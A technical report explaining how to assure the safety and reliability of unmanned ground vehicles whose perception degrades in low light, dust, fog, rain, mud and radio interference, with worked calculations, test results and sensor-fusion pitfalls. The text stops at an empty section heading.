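# Assuring the Safety and Reliability of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Changing Light, Dust, Weather and Interference

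## What has to be assured, and for which vehicle

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no person on board, driven by software, a remote operator or both. UGVs range from machines that one person can carry to mine haul trucks that weigh hundreds of tonnes fully loaded. Many work off-road, where dust, low sun, fog, snow and mud alter the data that reach the vehicle's computer, and people on foot may be a few metres away.

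Someone, such as the manufacturer's safety engineer, a site manager or an outside assessor, has to decide whether an unmanned ground vehicle is fit to start work and whether it may continue if the weather worsens. Engineers have long experience assessing much of the vehicle, including its brakes, steering and wiring. The main difficulty is the perception model, the learned component that turns sensor data into estimates of obstacles, people and drivable ground. Its accuracy changes with the conditions around the vehicle.

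### Current uses, and who does the driving

Mines already run driverless haul trucks in large numbers. At Roy Hill in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to the equipment maker Epiroc and the mining company Hancock Iron Ore (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). Construction is at an earlier stage. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes field tests of a large dump truck that runs Autoware, an open-source driving system built mainly for public roads. According to the paper, developers are now extending Autoware to farms as well.

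In defence logistics, the vehicles carry food, water, ammunition and batteries over the last few kilometres to forward positions, and bring wounded people back. Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). In one brigade with a dedicated ground-robot battalion, about 19 in 20 tasks were logistics or evacuation. The US Army plans to test supply-hauling robots for Arctic conditions at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

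Most of the Ukrainian vehicles have only limited autonomy. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a vehicle carrying nearly 200 kg of supplies, steered through a camera feed by an operator dozens of kilometres away. Bidochko writes that most systems sold as autonomous follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

Remote driving has its own failure modes. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, recalls in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that he once spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras clearly showed the ground just ahead of the tracks, so every few metres he stopped, switched feeds and tried to work out the shape of the terrain from flat images. His team's most common cause of mission failure was losing the radio link behind buildings and in ditches.

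A remote driver supplies human perception, even when the picture is poor. Without a driver, the radio link matters less, but nobody is watching when the software overlooks a person. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that safety duties and risks then shift from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Many vehicles combine the two modes, so an assessor needs to know who or what is supposed to spot people on each stretch of the route.

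### An example vehicle

The example vehicle is an invented uncrewed load carrier, and its figures are illustrative. It weighs two tonnes, runs on dirt tracks at a work site, and has a top speed of 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). Software drives it using cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning. People work nearby on foot, and some of them will step out from behind parked machines. At top speed the vehicle's kinetic energy is about 64 kilojoules. Halving the speed cuts that to a quarter, which is one reason slowing down is such a useful response to uncertainty.

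Both the speed and the sensor set are realistic. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a research vehicle of 11 to 13 kg that drives itself off-road at 6 to 10 m/s. The paper puts the software's limit at about 10 m/s, because above that speed motion smears the sensor data and the sensors' range leaves too little time to react. *One year in a forest* (2026) reports a twelve-month campaign in a subarctic climate, which recorded more than 64 km of data with a half-tonne UGV that had all four of the carrier's sensor types. People drove the vehicle manually on most runs, so the campaign is evidence that such a sensor set can be used through a northern winter, but much weaker evidence about autonomous driving there.

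### From sensor to brakes

Each of the carrier's sensors measures a different physical quantity.

- A **camera** measures the brightness and colour of the light that falls on each pixel. The image is rich in detail about what an object is, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Two cameras side by side provide one, from the shift between their images.
- A **lidar** sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Each echo gives the distance to a surface in a known direction, and thousands of them together form a three-dimensional cloud of points. It supplies its own light, so it works at night.
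- A **radar** does something similar with radio waves. The delay of the echo gives distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. The picture is coarser than a lidar's. Kolhe, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement*, credit radar with robustness to weather, lighting and airborne particles, but note that most research on estimating a vehicle's motion from radar comes from cities and that its off-road performance is less well understood.
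- A **satellite positioning** receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites and computes its own location. It provides no information at all about obstacles.

Most designs add an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

On AlphaTruck, Rana and colleagues combine successive lidar scans with inertial data to estimate the vehicle's position and orientation about 200 times a second. A model classifies vegetation and surface types in the camera images, including ground beyond the lidar's range, while the lidar data give the height of the ground and the position of obstacles. Both are used to map the terrain around the vehicle. The planner then simulates 600 possible sequences of steering and throttle commands over the next two seconds, scores each against the map, and uses the scores to compute the next command. When it uses its simpler model of the vehicle,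 it repeats this 50 times a second.

When a worker is standing on the carrier's track, light from her jacket reaches the camera and laser echoes from her body reach the lidar. The perception model detects a person and estimates her distance. The map marks that patch of ground as occupied, the planner rejects every path through it, the controller applies the brakes, and the tyres need enough grip on the dirt to stop the vehicle. If the perception model fails to detect her, which is called a missed detection, the map shows the ground as free. The vehicle can then drive into her even though the planner, the controller and the brakes all work as designed.

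Delays also cause harm. A lidar that completes ten scans a second leaves up to a tenth of a second between measurements of the worker, and the carrier travels 0.8 m in that time. Processing, planning and the brakes add further delay, and the carrier travels another 0.8 m for every tenth of a second they add.

Work sites strain nearly every link of this chain. Autoware's usual method for separating ground from obstacles applies thresholds for slope and height. Otsuki and colleagues found that on rough terrain, the method marks uneven ground as an obstacle at one setting and small rocks as ground at another. They also point out that height alone is not a sufficient test, because a vehicle may be able to drive through a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high. Excavation and grading make the previous day's map out of date. At the end of the chain, a change of load alters the vehicle's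 mass and centre of gravity, wheels slip, and the hydraulic actuators of heavy machines respond later than a car's. How early the perception model must detect a person therefore depends partly on the load and the track.

### Safety, reliability and assurance

Safety means avoiding harm. Reliability means that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions, and engineers usually express it as a probability. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, makes a similar distinction and adds that a highly reliable system can still be unsafe if its normal operation exposes people to danger.

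Suppose the carrier's function is to make 40 trips in a ten-hour shift on dry tracks. It treats every dust cloud as a solid obstacle, halts until the air clears, and completes only 25 trips. It has harmed nobody and may well be safe, but it is unreliable. A second carrier makes all 40 trips on time every day, but its perception model fails to report people who crouch. It is reliable, but it could hit someone kneeling on the track. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in the article *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She also holds that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any component. Strictly speaking, a perception model can therefore be good enough for a particular vehicle, speed and site, but it can't be safe in itself.

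In practice, safety and reliability conflict. Making the carrier quicker to stop usually improves safety but loses some trips, and filtering out dust to recover those trips may filter out a person as well. More frequent stopping also improves safety only up to a point, because a site crew that loses a third of its deliveries to false alarms has a strong reason to look for a way to switch the alarms off.

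Assurance is justified confidence in a vehicle's safety or reliability. ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard that sets the field's vocabulary (current edition December 2025), describes assurance in terms of claims backed by argument and evidence. An assurance case presents these claims, arguments and evidence in a structured form. A new carrier might be safe on its first morning, but if nobody has tested it in dust, nobody is justified in saying so, even after a month without accidents in dry, clear weather.

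### Why a learned model is harder to assure

An engineer can write a requirement that the carrier's braking software reach full brake pressure within a set number of milliseconds after a stop command arrives. Testers can check the code against that requirement, and for small programs they can sometimes prove that it always complies. An equivalent requirement for the perception model would have to state which arrangements of pixels and laser echoes contain a person, and nobody knows how to write one. Developers instead train the model on labelled examples, which substitute for the missing specification.

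The lack of a specification has practical consequences. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that specifications are the basis of unit tests and modular design as well as formal proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor needs a stated condition to check during operation. Examples are an incomplete substitute for a specification. The standard lidar detector in Autoware covers five classes of object: cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Otsuki and colleagues observe that a construction site also contains excavators, rocks, cones, earth banks and workers in high-visibility clothing.

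Ordinary programs seldom have complete specifications either, as Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, and software engineers mostly work until the result is good enough. She still considers generative AI different in kind, because it is statistical and any assurance about its output can only be probabilistic. The same reasoning applies to a perception model trained on examples. An engineer could, with effort, fill a gap in the brake software's specification, but it is not clear what filling such a gap would involve for perception.

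A probability is harder to use when it can change with conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, took a detector trained on road-vehicle images and counted how many of the people in a set of test images it found, both overall and by weather and time of day.

| Conditions (road-vehicle images) | People present | People found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
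| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The count gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one in plain view nearby, and a moving vehicle gets many images of the same person, so the low figures do not mean that a car with this detector would run down a third of the pedestrians it met. The important comparison is between rows. Twenty-two people are too few to give a precise rate in fog, but a 95% interval that treats them as independent cases runs from roughly 10% to 43%, well below the daylight figure. The overall 65% does not reveal this, because fog contributes almost nothing to the total. It would be the wrong figure to rely on at a site where fog sits in the pit every autumn morning.

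### The steps of the job

Anyone assuring the carrier, or judging someone else's assurance case for it, therefore needs to know how well perception works in each condition, how often that condition occurs, and what the carrier does when perception fails. The work has eight steps.

1. **Identify what degrades perception.** For the carrier the list starts with low sun, dust from passing trucks, mud on the lidar window, rain, and interference with satellite signals. Degradation here means a loss of performance large enough to break a safety requirement; a slightly noisier image does not count.
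2. **Specify the domain.** The developer writes down the conditions under which the vehicle is designed to operate, its operational design domain (ODD), and compares them with the conditions that actually occur at the site.
3. **Set requirements.** "Do not hit people" has to become something a test can check, such as the distance at which the model must report a person and how often it may fail to do so.
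4. **Measure coverage.** This is the share of the stated conditions, and of their combinations, that data or tests have exercised. Dust at noon and clear air at midnight do not add up to dust at midnight.
5. **Test.** Simulation, proving grounds and field trials each provide evidence that the others cannot.
6. **Estimate reliability.** The failure rate in each condition counts in proportion to how often the condition occurs in use, and the estimate needs an honest statement of its uncertainty.
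7. **Monitor.** Conditions will arise that no test included, so a runtime monitor checks during operation whether perception can still be trusted.
8. **Respond.** When the monitor raises an alarm, the carrier can slow down, hand over to a remote operator, or enter a minimal risk condition, the state it adopts when it cannot safely continue. Often that is a stop, but on a blind bend with a loaded truck close behind, stopping may be the more dangerous choice.

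## How light, dust, weather and interference degrade perception

The first of the eight steps is to find out which conditions can make the carrier's perception fail, and how. An assessor needs the whole chain from physical cause to danger, so a list of conditions alone is little help. At sunrise, for example, glare saturates the part of the camera image where a worker is standing. Those pixels hold no trace of the worker, so the perception model detects nobody and the carrier keeps driving.

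Most such chains end in one of three errors. The model may miss an obstacle or a person. It may detect an obstacle that isn't there, causing the carrier to brake unnecessarily. Or the software may compute the wrong position, so the carrier can drive off the edge of the track while the software places it on the planned route.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* also lists causes unrelated to the air: the vehicle's own vibration and movement, and objects that are dirty or partly hidden. For example, a high-visibility jacket is harder to see when it is caked in mud.

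### Light

A camera pixel can record only a limited range of brightness. Above that range its output stays at the maximum (saturation), and below it the signal is lost in noise. A low sun saturates the part of the image around it. Some of its light also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the glass, which washes out the rest of the image. If the carrier's track runs east, this happens every clear morning.

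*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five camera models detected a stop sign, mostly in a driving simulator, with real footage as a qualitative check. Fog and low sun reduced detection the most. Their effect grew with distance, and grew further when something partly covered the sign. The study covers only road vehicles and one kind of object, but the effect of distance also matters for the carrier, which has to detect people early enough to stop.

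Driving in the dark is harder off-road than in a city, where street lamps light the road. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards All-Day Perception for Off-Road Driving* that the range of ordinary cameras shrinks severely on unlit tracks, and that bends and obstructions worsen the problem. On a bend, headlights point straight ahead instead of along the track. A thermal infrared camera works in the dark because it records the heat that surfaces give off. However, its images have low contrast, and models that process one frame at a time produce a drivable area that flickers and breaks into pieces. Wang and colleagues raised the overlap between predicted and true drivable ground from 79.1% to 82.9% by combining information from several frames.

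Sudden changes in light cause a different fault, because a camera takes time to adjust its exposure. When the carrier leaves a dark shed, the first frames may be almost white. If the camera needs half a second to recover, the carrier travels 4 m at top speed with very little usable image. The headlights of an oncoming haul truck can have the same effect at night. *Future Mining* (2026) lists headlight glare among the routine causes of poor visibility, both underground and on surface haul roads.

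Sunlight affects lidar too. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a test in which a lidar was exposed to light up to the strongest level measured on a desert surface in Nevada. The average intensity of the echoes fell by 47%, while the number of points from the target stayed the same. Counting points would not reveal this change, but it could affect dust filters, which often depend on intensity.

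### Dust

At construction sites, Otsuki and colleagues found that dust came from wind, tyres on dry soil, material spilling from moving trucks, loading and dumping, and engine exhaust. In mines, blasting and crushing also produce dust. The carrier's own wheels and the truck it follows are two of the worst sources for the carrier, because their dust clouds move along with it.

When a laser pulse enters a dust cloud, the particles scatter part of the light back to the lidar. The lidar then registers a surface where there is none, which can appear as an obstacle at the cloud's near edge. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (Bartlett, 2019), a thesis on a wheeled drone for exploring tunnels, shows an example in which dust appeared as a wall in the point cloud. The rest of the pulse is weaker and may not produce a detectable echo from a worker behind the cloud. Ordinary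 cameras are no substitute in these conditions, as *Future Mining* describes colour images as functionally useless in dense dust, thick smoke or water vapour.

A lidar's settings determine which of these errors dominates. One pulse can produce several echoes, such as one from dust at 6 m and another from a worker at 15 m. Many lidars let the user choose which echoes to keep.

- In **strongest-return** mode the lidar keeps the echo with the most received signal. Thick dust nearby often produces that echo, and the cloud then fills the data.
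- In **last-return** mode it keeps the farthest valid echo. In the field tests by Otsuki and colleagues, this preserved much more of the ground and of the objects behind the dust.

Last-return mode helps only if the lidar receives an echo from behind the dust. If the cloud absorbs or scatters too much of the pulse, the last echo comes from the dust itself. The mode can also lose thin objects in clear air. When a beam clips a thin branch and then hits the ground behind it, the lidar keeps only the ground echo.

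Airborne dust usually reflects weakly, so a filter can remove dust that remains in the data by using intensity, the strength the lidar reports for each echo. Otsuki and colleagues marked every last-return point whose intensity was 1 or lower, and these points closely matched the dust and the ground it obscured. Traffic cones and a mannequin behind the cloud had intensities well above that threshold. Deleting the weak points that did not belong to the ground removed phantom obstacles and kept the mannequin.

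This works on one lidar. It breaks down when software merges the data from several and applies one threshold to all of them, because intensity has no common scale. Otsuki and colleagues found different ranges for spinning and solid-state lidars, for different manufacturers, and even for different models from the same manufacturer. A value that means "dust" on one sensor may mean "dark clothing" on another. Their solution has four steps:

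1. Flag weak points separately for each lidar, using a threshold chosen for that sensor.
2. Merge the point clouds, with the flagged points still included.
3. Separate ground from everything else. Deleting the flagged points before this step would make the estimate of the ground unstable.
4. Delete flagged points that are not ground, and pass the rest to the object detector.

The filter assumes that people reflect more strongly than dust, but a test with one mannequin behind one cloud is weak evidence for that. The tests also showed that dust lowers the measured intensity of the ground behind it. A thick enough cloud should do the same to a person, and the filter would then remove the person from the data. Strong sunlight may further narrow the difference in intensity between people and dust.

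A second check can reduce this risk. Afzalaghaeinaeini, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information*, first select low-intensity points and then delete only those with few neighbours, since dust is usually more scattered than a solid surface. Otsuki and colleagues consider neighbour searches generally too slow for real-time use. *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications* trains a model to filter dust instead, and its developers are applying it to underground loaders, with field results still to come. This puts a second learned component in front of the first, so an assessor has to determine how often the filter deletes points that belong to people.

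### How quickly the lidar signal fades

How thick is too thick? A short calculation gives the scale. Air that contains fog or dust removes a fixed fraction of the light for each metre of path, and the extinction coefficient, *a*, expresses how strongly it does so. Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the horizon has fallen to 2% of its original value. Contrast falls as exp(−*aR*) over a distance *R*, so exp(−*aV*) = 0.02, which gives

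*a* ≈ 3.912 / *V*.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so fog multiplies the signal returned in clear air by exp(−2*aR*), where *a* is the fog's extinction coefficient and *R* is the distance to the target. For a worker a little over two seconds ahead at the carrier's top speed, *R* is 17.7 m.

| Visibility | Extinction coefficient, per metre | Share of the clear-air signal left at 17.7 m |
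|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.020 | 50% |
| 100 m | 0.039 | 25% |
| 50 m | 0.078 | 6% |
| 20 m | 0.196 | 0.1% |

Each time visibility halves, the fraction of the lidar signal that remains is squared, so the signal weakens slowly at first and then drops sharply. At 20 m visibility, the worker is still nominally within sight, but the lidar receives a thousandth of its usual signal.

Whether a thousandth is enough depends on how much signal the lidar has to spare. Suppose it can just detect a dark target at 200 m in clear air. An echo weakens with the square of the distance, so at 17.7 m the same target returns about 128 times the minimum detectable signal. Fog with 50 m visibility weakens this echo by a factor of 16, which leaves it at eight times the minimum. Fog with 20 m visibility weakens it by a factor of about 1,000, to roughly an eighth of the minimum. The lidar therefore stops detecting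 the worker at some visibility between 50 m and 20 m.

These figures are a visible-light approximation and are good only for orders of magnitude. Visibility refers to green light at 550 nm, whereas many lidars use infrared light at 905 nm or about 1,550 nm. According to *Long-range micro-pulse aerosol lidar at 1.5 um with an up-conversion single-photon detector* (2014), the link between visibility and attenuation depends on both the wavelength and the particles. The definition of visibility also varies. *Adaptive inversion algorithm for 1.5 um visibility lidar* (2017) uses a contrast threshold of 5%, which changes the constant to about 3.0 and the last two results to about 12% and 0.5%.

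The calculation also assumes the same density everywhere along the beam. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) makes this assumption for its fog tests, and adds that fog also changes how strongly the target reflects. Dust is much patchier, so the useful quantity is optical depth, the extinction added up along the whole path. *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust* (Goodin, Durst and colleagues, 2013) reports laboratory and field measurements of two common types of lidar, in which optical depth predicted very closely how likely the dust was to return an echo (R² above 0.95). A visibility reading from the site's weather mast may therefore be of little use for assessing the dust cloud behind a particular truck.

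### Fog, rain, snow and mud

Lidars can report phantom points, which are echoes from the air itself, long before fog hides anything. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* counted these points for three road-vehicle lidars in natural weather. One began to report them when visibility dropped below 2,500 m, another below 800 m, and the third reported almost none at any visibility. At a visibility of 2,500 m, the calculation above predicts a loss of only about 5% of the signal from the worker. It is therefore unsafe to apply one lidar's fog limit to another, and the limit needs to be reassessed if the supplier changes.

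In dense fog, the main danger becomes missed detections. A lidar receives a continuous trace of returning light, which its electronics reduce to a few peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that keeps the whole trace, shows that the usual peak detection discards most object returns in dense fog. Some of the light reflected from a worker may therefore reach the sensor but be discarded before the perception model can use it. How much the full trace improves detection has not yet been tested.

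*The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions*, a review of earlier studies, ranks fog as worse for lidar than rain or snow because fog scatters more light back. This order may not hold for cameras. Raindrops on the lens bend and blur the image, and they remain after the shower has passed. Falling snow can add scattered phantom points to the lidar data, and snow on the ground hides the edge of the track.

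Mud is worse in one respect, because neither a pause nor a change in the weather removes it. In the lidar test where sunlight cut intensity by 47%, mud on the sensor window, applied in a pattern taken from an off-road fleet, also reduced both the signal and the number of points. Dirt on the window weakens the pulse on the way out and the echo on the way back. A film that passes half the light each way leaves a quarter of the signal, which halves the maximum range at which the lidar can detect a given target. On a clear day, a carrier with this film might drive for hours without an obvious fault, because it still detects everything nearby.

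Weather also changes the ground. A puddle can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the data where the ground should be, and it may show a reflection of the sky in a camera image. *AGT-CV* (2026), an off-road dataset with mud, puddles and patches of snow, records vehicle ruts so deep that the researchers' robot nearly rolled over. If a model correctly identifies such ground as mud but labels it passable, the vehicle may overturn.

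Rain also reduces tyre grip. For a road vehicle at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt, using friction coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. In rain, the carrier may therefore need more distance to stop as well as detecting a worker at shorter range. Fraunhofer IESE says that off-road friction can change during the day without any obvious change in the ground's appearance.

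### Interference

Satellite positioning signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and other radio signals can drown them out. The receiver then gives no position, and the vehicle has to estimate its movement from its other sensors, with an error that grows over time. A falsified signal is more dangerous because the receiver gives a plausible but wrong position. No data appears to be missing, so the vehicle may steer smoothly off the track.

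This is hard to cope with at work sites, where the carrier depends most on satellite positioning and its backup is weakest. Otsuki and colleagues note that satellite positioning is generally reliable at construction sites because the sky is open. The usual alternative, matching lidar data to a map, works poorly where there are few distinctive features and excavators keep changing the terrain.

Min, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, tested how far a planner can compensate for inaccurate satellite positioning. They shifted recorded routes to imitate positioning errors, gave the planner these routes together with lidar maps, and compared its output with the path the vehicle had taken. The better of two methods achieved a hit rate of 0.63 for paths within two metres of the true one, but an error of two metres can put a wheel over the edge of a narrow dirt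 track.

Satellite signals are absent underground, so a vehicle often relies on lidar to track its own movement. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, drove a ground robot through a tunnel that they had filled with dense artificial smoke. On one route, the lidar kept supplying data of declining quality, and the position estimate drifted far from the one based on radar. On another, the lidar stopped sending new scans and the position estimate stopped updating. Checking for an old timestamp would reveal the second failure, but the first needs a different check because the drifting estimate looks up to date. The team had no independent record of the true path, so it used the radar estimate as its reference in smoke. The results therefore show that the two estimates disagreed, but not how accurate the radar was.

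Sensors can also interfere with one another. A lidar that picks up a pulse from a nearby lidar may record a point where there is no surface. Interference from another radar can create a false target, or raise the background noise until it hides a weak reflector such as a person. Both problems are more likely when a fleet crowds around one loading area. Electromagnetic noise from motors, radios or power electronics can corrupt data in the cables, causing grainy images or missing frames. A bright lamp or laser can saturate a camera as the sun does, but from any direction and at any hour.

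Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States tested several of these effects on moving vehicles in the TORVICE trial (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment). The trial ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia (Savage, *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia*). One of the vehicles was the Viking, a six-wheeled UGV that can carry up to 750 kg for uses including last-mile logistics. The British government's account, Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, describes many missions, including route reconnaissance, during which the Australian team generated the interference. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) lists the types of interference as electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on positioning, navigation and timing, and states that the vehicles carried no weapons.

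U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) states that the trial's purpose was to identify and resolve vulnerabilities. None of the three official accounts gives a failure rate or describes which effect caused which error, so the trial provides no figures for the assurance case. It is still a good reason to put deliberate interference on the carrier's hazard list.

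### How far measured accuracy falls

*Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (Alves Ferreira Neto, 2022), a doctoral thesis, provides the most useful measurements of off-road perception in dust, at night and in rain. It tested nine versions of a camera model that labels each pixel as drivable ground, a type of obstacle or background. Many of the images came from a Brazilian test track built to resemble an open-pit mine, where a pickup truck drove across in front of the cameras to raise dust. The models were scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how closely the predicted area for each class overlaps the correct one. For each class, the number of pixels in both areas is divided by the number in either, and the results are averaged over the classes, so a perfect score is 100%.

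The table shows the scores of the version that the thesis rates best overall for quality, then the range of losses across all nine versions.

| Condition | Clear-day score | Score in the condition | Loss, in points | Loss across all nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust by day | 87.1% | 84.8% | 2.3 | from a gain of 0.8 to a loss of 3.2 |
| Night | 87.1% | 85.4% | 1.7 | 0 to 5.7 |
| Night with dust | 87.1% | 65.7% | 21.4 | 9.0 to 21.4 |
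| Rain, on other unpaved roads | 75.5% | 60.3% | 15.2 | 8.3 to 22.9 |
| Synthetic fog | 87.0% | 66.6% | 20.4 | 17.3 to 28.7 |
| Synthetic noise | 87.0% | 31.1% | 55.9 | 25.1 to 66.5 |

Dust alone lowered this model's score by 2.3 points and night alone by 1.7. Together they lowered it by 21.4 points, more than five times what adding the separate losses would predict. A likely reason is that headlights illuminate the dust in front of the vehicle and leave the scene beyond the dust dark.

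The small loss in daytime dust should be interpreted with caution. The thesis varied the share of dusty images in the test set from none to all, which does not show how the models perform as dust thickens. The project's training images also covered night, rain and dust, giving the models an advantage they would lack at a site with a different kind of dust. Finally, mIoU is calculated from pixels, and a worker crouching 18 m away covers so few of them that a model can miss her with hardly any change in its score.

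Scores fall more steeply in tests with graded severity. *RESBev* (2026) reports results for four road-vehicle models that use camera images to produce an overhead map of the surroundings, tested with synthetic snow at three levels. The score is again intersection over union.

| Model | Clear | Light snow | Moderate snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | 55.7% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 12.6% |
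| BEVFormer | 46.7% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8% | 21.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| LSS | 33.0% | 17.7% | 8.3% | 4.8% |

SimpleBEV scores highest of the four models in clear conditions but loses more than half its score at the lowest level of snow, while BEVFormer keeps about half its score even at the highest level. A buyer who compared the models on a clear day would choose the wrong one for a snowy site. However, the snow is artificial, and its three levels do not correspond to any visibility someone could measure at a site.

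A lidar model can also score well on a benchmark and still make far too many errors for a vehicle that works among people. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests models on eight kinds of corrupted road data, including fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and interference between lidars. Its main measure divides a model's error by that of an older reference model, so a good score means only that the new model makes fewer errors than the old one.

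Newer off-road datasets are larger and cover more conditions, but they have not yet replaced the thesis as a source of figures for each condition. Min and colleagues' ORAD-3D dataset contains 57,808 frames, about a quarter of them in fog, a quarter in rain and 8% in snow. It has no category for dust. Its published results combine all weather in one score, and snow has almost no effect on that score because it accounts for only 343 of the 12,164 test frames. Wang and colleagues labelled 24,314 infrared frames, 10,889 of them from dusk or night, but they also report a single score for all light levels. Both datasets are a good source of test images for the carrier's developer, who would still have to calculate the results for each condition and collect dust images separately.

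### Failures that the sensors share

Developers usually respond to these weaknesses by combining sensors, which they call sensor fusion. It works well when the sensors fail for different reasons. The next table summarises the main effects on typical products, though a particular product may do better or worse.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Satellite positioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun, dazzling light | Saturated or washed-out image | Lower intensity, most points remain | No direct effect | No effect |
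| Darkness | Range limited to the headlights | No loss | No loss | No effect |
| Dense dust or smoke | Little or no usable image | Phantom wall, lost objects behind it | Small effect | No effect |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Phantom points, then lost objects | Small effect | No effect |
| Heavy rain or snow | Drops on the lens, hidden track edges | Scattered phantom points, weaker echoes | Some loss of signal | Little effect |
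| Mud on the sensor | Blocked or blurred areas | Fewer points, shorter range | Weaker signal if thick and wet | Little effect |
| Strong vibration | Blurred image | Distorted point cloud | Less precise measurements | Little effect |
| Radio interference | Only through cables and electronics | Only through cables and electronics | Noise or false targets | Lost or false position |
| Underground | Only artificial light | Few distinctive features | False echoes from walls | No signal |

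Cameras and lidar complement each other at night and in glare, but not in dust, smoke or fog, because both depend on light that passes through the same air. A splash from a puddle can also cover both sensors at once.

Average miss rates hide how often two sensors fail together in bad conditions. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of the people on the track. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same person 1% of the time. Now suppose fog is present 5% of the time, and each sensor misses 90% of people in fog and about 6% otherwise. Each sensor's average is still 10%, but both now miss the same person about 4.4% of the time overall and 81% of the time in fog. An assurance case that multiplies the two averages would understate the risk more than fourfold overall and about 80-fold in fog.

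Radar is the obvious third sensor, since dust and fog affect it far less. The tunnel experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues supports using radar to track the vehicle's position in smoke, but they did not test it for detecting people, which is harder. A human body reflects radio waves much less than a truck does, and radar's resolution is coarse, so the echo from a large machine can hide a worker standing beside it.

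Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee better perception, even in ordinary conditions. In the ORAD-3D tests of drivable-ground detection, Min and colleagues found that a camera-only model scored 70.3%, while two models that combined camera and lidar scored 62.4% and 65.9%. The camera-only model had a more powerful design, so the comparison doesn't prove that lidar made detection worse. It does mean that the number of sensors on a vehicle is poor evidence of how well it perceives.

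Combining the sensors in software also involves a trade-off. If the carrier brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, any dust cloud can stop it. If it brakes only when two sensors detect an obstacle, mud on one sensor's window can keep it from braking for a person the other sensor has detected.

A system that fuses data from several sensors can also miss objects for reasons unrelated to weather. Fusion requires knowing exactly where each sensor sits on the vehicle and when it took each measurement. Otsuki and colleagues point out that crews often have to take large construction vehicles apart for transport, remove or move the sensors, and check the alignment again on uneven ground. If one sensor ends up pointing one degree to the side, an object 17.7 m away appears about 30 cm from its true position. The software may then treat one worker as two weak detections and discard both. The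 failure of a shared clock, power supply or computer can disable every sensor at once. A fused perception model trained without examples of kneeling workers may also fail to report one, even when every sensor has recorded him clearly.

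## Specifying the operating domain

If the developer writes in the carrier's ODD that it "works by day in light dust", a tester who has just watched a run behind a haul truck cannot tell whether the run was inside that domain. The carrier cannot check this automatically either, because "light dust" does not correspond to any sensor output. One careful shift supervisor may call dust light only if she can see a parked truck 200 m away, while an equally careful colleague still calls it light when he can see one only 50 m away. By the earlier extinction table, the lidar signals in these two conditions differ eightfold.

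A usable limit has a number, a unit and a stated way to measure it. Without these, testers cannot tell which runs were within the limit, and a site manager has no basis for keeping the vehicle out of service in bad conditions.

### Rules borrowed from road vehicles

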